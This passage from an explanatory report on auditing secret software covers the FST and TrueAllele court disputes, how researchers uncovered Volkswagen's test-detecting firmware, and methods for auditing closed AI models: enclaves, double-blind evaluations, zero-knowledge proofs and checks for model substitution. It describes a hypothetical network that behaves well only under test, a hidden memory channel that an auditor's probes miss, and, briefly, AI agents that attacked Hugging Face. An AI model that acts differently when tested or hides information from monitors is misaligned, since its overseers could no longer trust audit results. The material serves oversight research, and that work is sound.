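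The code alone would have shown only that FST dropped some locations. Adams and others could show that the laboratory had not disclosed this because they also had the published method and the validation records, and neither mentioned it. The function that dropped locations may have been added after a validation study, in which case the laboratory had validated a different program from the one it used. Researchers later examined 439 of the laboratory's validation samples, and 104 triggered the function.

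In 2017 Judge Valerie Caproni lifted the protective order at ProPublica's request, according to a ProPublica report carried by SOFREP, and ProPublica published the code. The medical examiner's office phased out FST.

### The argument over TrueAllele

TrueAllele, a rival program from Cybergenetics, still had secret source code when prosecutors in New Jersey used it against Corey Pickett. Police had arrested him after a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2017. Analysts couldn't interpret the DNA on the guns with conventional methods, but TrueAllele's results connected him to a revolver. His lawyers asked for the source code to use at a hearing on whether the software was reliable enough for a jury to see its results.

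Cybergenetics offered to let an expert read the code on the company's computer, under supervision, and take handwritten notes. An expert who breached confidentiality would be automatically liable for a million dollars. Adams, whom the defence had hired, objected that he also needed to run the code and discuss it with biologists and statisticians. Mark Perlin, the company's co-founder and the prosecution's expert, inadvertently supported him by estimating that a person reading the 170,000 lines at ten an hour would need about eight and a half years.

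In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, sided with Pickett and held that defendants who show a specific need may have the source code of new DNA software of this kind, along with its design documents, test records, bug reports and change logs. A protective order must keep the material confidential. To judge the need, a court considers whether expert testimony supports the request, how specific the request is, how to protect the company's secrets, and anything particular to the case.

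Prosecutors had cited 36 validation studies and 18 courts that had refused similar requests. The judges noted that Perlin had written six of the seven studies published in peer-reviewed journals and had advised on the seventh. The earlier courts had relied largely on his testimony and such studies, and had then cited one another's rulings. The studies, testimony and rulings did not establish whether the code correctly implemented the published method. One of the organisations supporting Pickett added that the version used in his case was newer than every study.

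However, the judges decided only that the defence could examine TrueAllele's code, not that the program was faulty. Some of their evidence for the value of code review was also weak. They relied on errors in another program, STRmix, but acknowledged that testing had revealed those errors before anyone read the code. STRmix (2021) complained that some of the briefs in the case contained incorrect information about its software, and in a filing in a later case, prosecutors for the State of New Jersey accused one of the experts of mischaracterising the errors. Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration in New Jersey TrueAllele source code* (2021) reports that the prosecutors in Pickett's case asked the court to reconsider, arguing that it had relied on incorrect information. FST is better evidence for code review, because its missing function was discovered only when an outsider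 could compare the code with the documents.

### Volkswagen on the road and on the rollers

Outsiders caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests without seeing its software code. Regulators normally tested cars on a chassis dynamometer, rollers that let the wheels turn while the car stays still, and followed a published schedule of speeds. In 2014 researchers reported that Volkswagen diesels emitted far more nitrogen oxides on real roads than in the laboratory, in some cases up to 40 times the legal limit. The US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of cheating in September 2015, and Scientific American reports that Volkswagen soon admitted that 11 million vehicles used the cheating software.

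The rules let manufacturers reduce emission controls for reasons such as protecting the engine, so higher emissions on the road than in the laboratory don't prove cheating. The University of Michigan reports that European governments later tested almost 150 diesel models in real driving. About 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and their makers claimed exemptions. *VW defeat devices*, by the ICCT, a research organisation that studies transport emissions, describes a seven-step method for finding suspicious changes by testing the vehicle alone. Having the software helps investigators learn what triggers a change.

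Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It* (2017), worked out how cars detected emissions tests by analysing firmware, the software stored in the engine's control unit. In Volkswagen's cars, the check was hidden behind a setting called the "acoustic condition". When the engine started, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. If these were within certain limits, a test might be under way, so the software kept emissions low.

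The software then tracked how far the car had gone since setting off. Each official test sets the distance a car should have covered at every moment, and for several tests the software stored an upper and a lower curve around that distance. One American test, for example, covers 17.77 km in 1,877 seconds, so a car that has gone 40 km by then can't be taking it. Once the car had strayed outside every pair of curves, the software switched to its ordinary driving mode. This could change the fuel injection and the amount of exhaust gas sent back through the engine, which affects nitrogen oxide emissions.

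Some firmware from December 2014, after California's regulator had begun investigating, also used the steering angle when checking for several of the test patterns. A car on rollers drives straight, so the firmware ruled out those tests if the wheel was turned more than 20 degrees for over a second.

Bosch, which made the control unit, had described the unit's software in long documents called function sheets. These are not generally public, but Contag and colleagues found copies on websites for people who modify their cars. The sheets named the variables and showed which parts of the engine control used the acoustic condition. The researchers couldn't be certain that the copies were authentic, so they checked key parts against the firmware. They never found a sheet for the version with the steering check, so they had to reconstruct that version from the code.

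The documents also helped show who was responsible. They carried Bosch's copyright, and the researchers found no sign that carmakers wrote any of the code. Carmakers adjusted it by setting numbers such as the points on the curves. Contag and colleagues call this strong evidence that Bosch created the device and Volkswagen enabled it.

Once the researchers knew the pattern, they wrote a program to search for it. The program successfully analysed 924 firmware files, typically in under two minutes each, and flagged 406. In 333 of those, at least one pair of curves was active. But the program recognised only devices like Volkswagen's. By hand, the researchers also found a simpler one in the Fiat 500X, which reduced the cleaning of its exhaust system 1,600 seconds (26 minutes and 40 seconds) after the engine started. Here too the documents were revealing, because the function sheet labelled one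 set of rules "homologation" (official approval) and the other "real driving". Those labels make an innocent explanation of the time limit much harder to believe than the code alone would. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could detect a test, and had not acknowledged a defeat device when the paper appeared.

### What source code can't show about a neural network

The reviewers of FST and the diesel firmware could point to the rule that caused the problem, such as the 0.97 or 20-degree threshold, because a person had written it into the software. Perlin described source code as "human-readable instructions" for the computer and the programmers. A language model's source code specifies its layers, so an order like the one in Pickett's case could be very useful in a dispute about architecture.

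The code would be much less useful for finding out what the model has learned. The 56 altered models that Sheshadri and colleagues built from Llama differed in their hidden behaviours or training, but the same code could run all of them because the differences were in the weights. A reviewer could understand every line of that code and still not know which model flattered users and which favoured Russia.

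Suppose a carmaker had trained a neural network to control its engines, and the network had learned to run them cleanly only on test rollers. The code would contain no acoustic condition, and no function sheet would describe one, because the carmaker might not know about it. Training records could still show whether the company had rewarded low emissions only during official tests. Researchers on the road would have measured the same gap between test and road emissions, since they didn't need to know how the software worked.

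## Methods for inspecting a model without disclosing it

The people who found the faults in FST and the diesel firmware had the code. Developers of closed language models rarely hand over the weights, so engineers have looked for ways to let an auditor test a model without receiving a copy. The methods differ in what the auditor can request and whom the auditor still has to trust.

### What each kind of access exposes

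The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, has mapped the risks that developers worry about. Its paper *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates how much each kind of access would help an attacker, based on three workshops and a set of consultations that involved 39 experts in all. "High" means the attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" means the access makes the attack noticeably easier, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. The table shows some of the ratings.

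| What the evaluator can do or see | Stealing the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering with it | Getting round safeguards | Accidental leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send queries | Medium | Low | Not rated | High | Low |
| Read the model's internals | High | Medium | Not rated | Medium | High |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | Not rated | High | High | Medium |
| See training data | Not rated | High | Medium | Low | High |
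| See evaluation data and results | Not rated | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Reach the computers that run it | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |

Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access overall, but auditors need it to fine-tune a model or to suppress particular neurons, such as its "Texas" neurons.

The row for reading internals covers everything from seeing a few activations to copying the weights file. An auditor who gets back one score per conversation has used the model's internals but could hardly steal the model that way, so a "high" rating is too severe for that arrangement. The paper itself recommends secure enclaves and environments that block exports to prevent theft.

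The ratings are expert judgements, which the report describes as indicative. Google supported the project. Few of the incidents in the report involved evaluators. The closest case is from 2023, when Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers and the full weights soon appeared on a file-sharing network.

### Sending the analysis to the model

A research interface lets an auditor inspect a model that stays on the developer's servers. The auditor might request the activations after layer 16 for a given prompt, and the server returns them. A more flexible interface accepts a short program that reads some activations, changes others and lets the model finish its answer. The developer can check the program before running it. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research service, runs researchers' code this way on large open models.

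Anyone can check a result from an open model by downloading the weights and repeating the experiment. With a closed model, the auditor must trust that the developer's numbers came from the right model and prompt. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, a simulated developer returned genuine activations from the wrong input, and the auditor's probe often missed the substitution. A research interface is therefore very useful when the developer is honest, but much less useful when the developer is dishonest.

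The auditor can also visit the developer's premises. Charnock and colleagues list precautions for such visits that other industries use routinely: document rooms, escorts, visitor screening, accounts that expire automatically, and logs of every file a visitor opens. In a supervised room, an auditor can follow the code from one file to the next and ask an engineer what a variable means, so a visit is the best of these methods for discovering something that nobody thought to list.

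Supervised visits take up the developer's staff time, and reading code is slow, as the estimate of eight and a half years to read TrueAllele's suggests. The auditor also has to trust that the model in the room is the real one, and the developer can see which tests they run. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy too, because without it their independence and results are hard to trust.

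### How an enclave shows which program ran

Confidential computing replaces some of this trust with hardware. It relies on a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how an outsider can check what an enclave is running:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise the chip's signature.
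2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory.
3. As each layer of software loads, the system computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
4. The auditor sends a random number. The chip signs a report containing that number and the fingerprints, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.
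5. The auditor, or someone the auditor trusts, rebuilds the software from its public source code and compares the fingerprints. The auditor sends the confidential test questions only if they all match.

The signed report is a hardware attestation, which shows that a genuine chip loaded a particular program. The attestation would be valid even if the program contained a line that copied the test questions to the developer, so somebody has to read the code.

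Inspecting a model without disclosing it is difficult when the code that runs the model is a trade secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. Adding two tables of numbers can be on the list, because it can't send data anywhere. The auditor can then be confident that the hidden code won't leak the test questions.

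An auditor of architecture, however, may need to read the hidden code, because a loop that runs 16 layers twice uses the same harmless operations as a stack of 32 different layers.

### The Gemini pilot

Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in August 2026, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that Google had tried double-blind evaluation on a closed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI tested the model with unreleased prompts from the industry group MLCommons, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content in a local context. OpenMined, the non-profit whose software managed the exchange, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the prompts or responses.

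The UK's AI Safety Institute ran an earlier trial in 2024. According to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Anthropic supplied an open-source model, GPT-2, as a stand-in, and the test data were five rows of a public biology dataset. Some accounts make the trial sound more impressive than it was. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the weights "remained private to Anthropic" and that the test ran in under two hours. The Gemini pilot was the first to protect real secrets on both sides.

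Trask and colleagues acknowledge that AVERI had to take some things on trust. Google found it too much work to rebuild the model's code using only open libraries, so outsiders couldn't inspect all of the code or restrict all of it to the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this limit. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the exact build of the enclave's operating system, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

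These gaps matter because the security argument assumes that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer won't conspire against the user. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the owner of the model under test. The arrangement was still better for AVERI than sending prompts through Google's ordinary interface, where they would have arrived as readable text and might have ended up in training data by accident. To misuse them in the pilot, Google would probably have had to deliberately subvert its own system.

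The pilot gave the evaluators only black-box access. The paper, most of whose authors work at Google or OpenMined, reports that the procedure worked but gives no scores for the model. It lists hiding the model's internal architecture as part of the next milestone, so auditors may know even less about a model's design as enclaves improve.

Security agencies are also cautious about the hardware. In its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, says the technology can make attacks harder but has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications. ANSSI doesn't consider it sufficient on its own to secure an entire system.

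### Getting activations out of an enclave

An enclave has no screen, keyboard or remote login, so an auditor can't add inspection tools to a model that is already running. The tools have to be part of the program that the enclave loads.

Alejandro Tlaie Boria, then at the Brussels think tank Pour Demain, tested this with Tinfoil, a company that provides enclaves. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), published on Tinfoil's website, describes the results. The test ran GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight graphics processors. A tool from the UK's AI Security Institute copied activations as each layer ran. Confidential computing slowed the model by 33.4% when the tool was copying activations and by 6.7% in ordinary use.

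Most of the extra delay occurs because the tool makes the central processor send instructions to the graphics processors one at a time. Generating one token takes hundreds of these instructions. Normally the software records the sequence once and replays it with a single instruction, but a replay skips the code that copies activations. The tool therefore turns recording off, and each instruction has to cross an encrypted link separately.

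In one set of timings, the same job took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with the inspection tool, and 2.168 seconds with the tool inside an enclave. The tool slowed the model much more than the enclave did, and together they made the job take almost five times as long. That delay would probably be acceptable to an auditor studying a few thousand conversations, but not to a company serving millions of customers. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better-designed tool could avoid much of the slowdown in the enclave by turning off recording only for the layers under study.

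Tinfoil has a commercial interest in these results, and Tlaie has led OpenMined's work on AI audits since September. The test shows that the tools run in an enclave, but because GLM-5.1 is open, it doesn't show that a developer would let an auditor use them on a secret model.

### A design for closed models

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a complete three-part system for such models. An enclave runs the model. An Evaluation Instrumentation Interface gives the auditor a standard way to obtain "analytical signals" without seeing the raw weights. A governed egress pipeline controls what leaves the enclave and limits how much of the model could leak. Pour Demain's design, as McCann-Sayles and Verma describe it, is similar and would let auditors capture and steer activations, compute gradients, and see which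 experts a token passes through in a mixture-of-experts model.

Running the auditor's probe inside the enclave and releasing only its scores limits how much of the model can leak. In the smallest Llama 3 model, for example, each of the 32 layers produces 4,096 two-byte numbers per token, or about 262,000 bytes per token in total. Exporting these numbers for 3,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each would release 786 gigabytes, almost 50 times the size of the model's weights. If only one four-byte score per conversation leaves the enclave, the total is 12 kilobytes, and even malicious code that disguised pieces of the weights as scores could leak no more than that.

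Limiting the amount of data released protects a model's weights well but its architecture much less. A single digit can reveal that a model runs its layers twice, and one full list of activations reveals its width. To keep the design secret, someone would also have to check what each result reveals. If the developer did this, it would see the auditor's findings first and could block them. The ICML paper describes three ways of deploying the system, each of which divides trust differently.

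The paper describes the underlying hardware as ready for production use, a more confident view than ANSSI's, but says the instrumentation layer still needs to be built and tested. It suggests starting with a pilot facility. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also reports a gap between possible and existing secure auditing infrastructure.

### Mathematical proof instead of trusted hardware

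A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. No trusted chip is involved. The method starts with a commitment, which fixes a secret number while hiding it. One kind uses two public numbers, g and h, and a random mask r:

C(w, r) = g^w × h^r,

with the arithmetic done in a large finite system, so that nobody can feasibly work backwards to w.

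Take a toy model with two secret weights, 2 and 5, which multiplies them by two inputs and adds the results. The developer publishes a commitment to each weight, C₁ and C₂, with masks r₁ and r₂. The auditor chooses the inputs 3 and 1. The developer replies that the answer is 3 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 11 and also reveals the combined mask, s = 3r₁ + r₂. The auditor then checks that

C₁³ × C₂ = g^11 × h^s.

If the two sides match, the answer came from the committed weights, and the auditor still doesn't know what those weights are.

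But the answers can reveal the weights. If the auditor then chooses the inputs 1 and 1 and gets 7, subtracting one equation from the other shows that twice the first weight is 4. The auditor can work out both weights from two answers, even though the proofs leaked nothing else. So a zero-knowledge audit also needs limits on what the auditor may ask.

A real neural network also contains operations that are harder to express as addition and multiplication. The developer has to translate each operation into equations and prove that all the equations hold, which takes far more computation than running the model.

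In 2024, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues extended the idea to whole audits with ZKAudit. The developer commits to its training data and weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can then request a calculation on the data or the model, such as a search for a copyrighted work, and receive the result with a proof that it is correct. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that privacy-preserving tools, including enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs, probably still needed to handle large computations more efficiently before companies could rely on them at scale.

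In their usual form, these proofs require the auditor to know which calculation the developer proved, and for a neural network the architecture defines that calculation. If the developer supplies only a short key for checking the proof, the auditor has to trust whoever derived the key from the design. The method is therefore much better suited to hiding weights than to hiding the architecture.

### When the developer decides what an auditor can request

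Even if a research interface, or any inspection tool built into an enclave, is secure, an auditor can request an activation only by knowing that it exists and what it means. Llama's published design supplies this information. The developer of a closed model would have to provide a list of available quantities, and the list might leave out the important one.

A model might carry two lists of numbers from layer to layer. One is the familiar list r that becomes the next token. The other, s, is a small memory that the last few layers read. The interface returns r after every layer, with no indication that s exists. An auditor who wants to know whether the model tailors its answers to a user's politics trains classifiers on r, finds no trace of them, and reports good evidence that the model doesn't tailor its answers. But the model has stored the user's politics in s. This can happen without the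 developer lying, because its engineers may have built the interface for an older model or thought of s as a technical detail.

The auditor could test whether the list is complete by swapping values between two questions. The first is about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the second is the same question about Oakland, with the same number of tokens. Halfway through the Dallas run, the auditor replaces every listed quantity, at every position in the text, with its value from the Oakland run. If the list is complete, the rest of the computation no longer depends on Dallas, so the logits must match those from the Oakland run. If "Austin" still scores higher than it did in the Oakland run, some unlisted quantity is carrying information about Dallas.

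This test requires permission to change the model's internals, which RUSI's experts consider the riskiest kind of access. It could also miss a memory that the model uses only for political questions, because its two questions are about geography. And it can't reveal that the interface omits an earlier stage. If a block of layers runs twice and the interface offers only the values from the second run, the swap still succeeds because those values include everything the later steps need.

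A better interface would build its list automatically by recording every intermediate value the program computes. That list would include s and both runs of the block, but it would also reveal most of the architecture, which the developer wanted to keep secret. One compromise is to show the full list to a single reviewer, bound by confidentiality, who certifies that the auditor's shorter list omits nothing important.

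*auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* proposes using an open-source language model as the reviewer, running it inside an enclave to check a laboratory repeatedly. The model could read code that no outsider may see and answer one agreed question, such as whether any layer runs more than once. However, language models make mistakes when they read evidence, as METR's team found at OpenAI, and the developer could give the model the wrong code.

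An enclave could measure opaque serial depth without relying on a language model's judgement, by running a public counting program on the secret design and releasing a single number with an attestation. That would address the main weakness of Redwood's interviews, that employees can't confirm a calculation they haven't done. The auditor would still have to establish that the design in the enclave is the one the company uses.

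### Is the inspected model the one in use?

All these methods produce findings about a particular copy of a model, while customers use another copy on other computers.

A hash is the natural way to link the audited model to the deployed one. The enclave computes a hash of the weights during the audit, and the servers compute one when they load the model. Changing a single weight changes the hash. But developers can have innocent reasons to change the file. If a company stores the weights with fewer digits to save money, the hashes no longer match, although the model may behave almost identically. The company could do this conversion inside an enclave too, and publish an attestation that the enclave produced the new file from the audited one.

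The attestation also has to fingerprint the code and all the settings that affect the answers, not just the weights. If the number of loops is a setting, a company could double it after the audit without changing the weights file. It could change hidden instructions and safety filters the same way.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) proposes running safety benchmarks in an enclave and letting users verify that they are dealing with a compliant model. For this to work, the model that answers users also has to run in an enclave, and their software has to check that enclave's attestation before sending a question.

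*OpenPcc* (2026) shows that part of this is practical. It serves a model from enclaves and keeps a tamper-proof log of the software. On a small Llama model, its own checks added a single-digit percentage to each request's processing time. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) puts the delay from the enclave itself at just under 1% for a larger model with long inputs. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds a signature to every result before it leaves the enclave, which could help in a dispute months later about which model produced an answer.

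The biggest flagship models are harder to inspect. Trask and colleagues expect these models to need clusters of many linked enclaves, a setup the team has not yet tried. They also speculate that if a model tampered with its own weights or test software, the fingerprints would stop matching and the enclave would halt. But the system they describe takes fingerprints only when software loads, so it would have to keep taking them while the model ran to catch later tampering.

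Attestation also covers only the servers that provide it. A developer could send customers who check attestations to the audited model and everyone else to a different one. Statistical tests for substitution might detect this, but for a closed model the reference answers would have to come from the attested servers.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a method that doesn't need chips that both sides trust. Devices on the network record what goes in and out of the computers, and separate machines rerun some of the computations. If 1% of answers came from a different model, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The plan requires guards and inspectors to make sure the wiring is as described, and an honest rerun must reproduce the original answer closely enough to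 compare. Cai and colleagues found that this is difficult across different computers.

Recording network traffic can cover unreleased models, which checks by customers miss. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on the unreleased HPIM, so no customer's software would have requested its attestation. Recording devices in the right part of the data centre would have captured its traffic.
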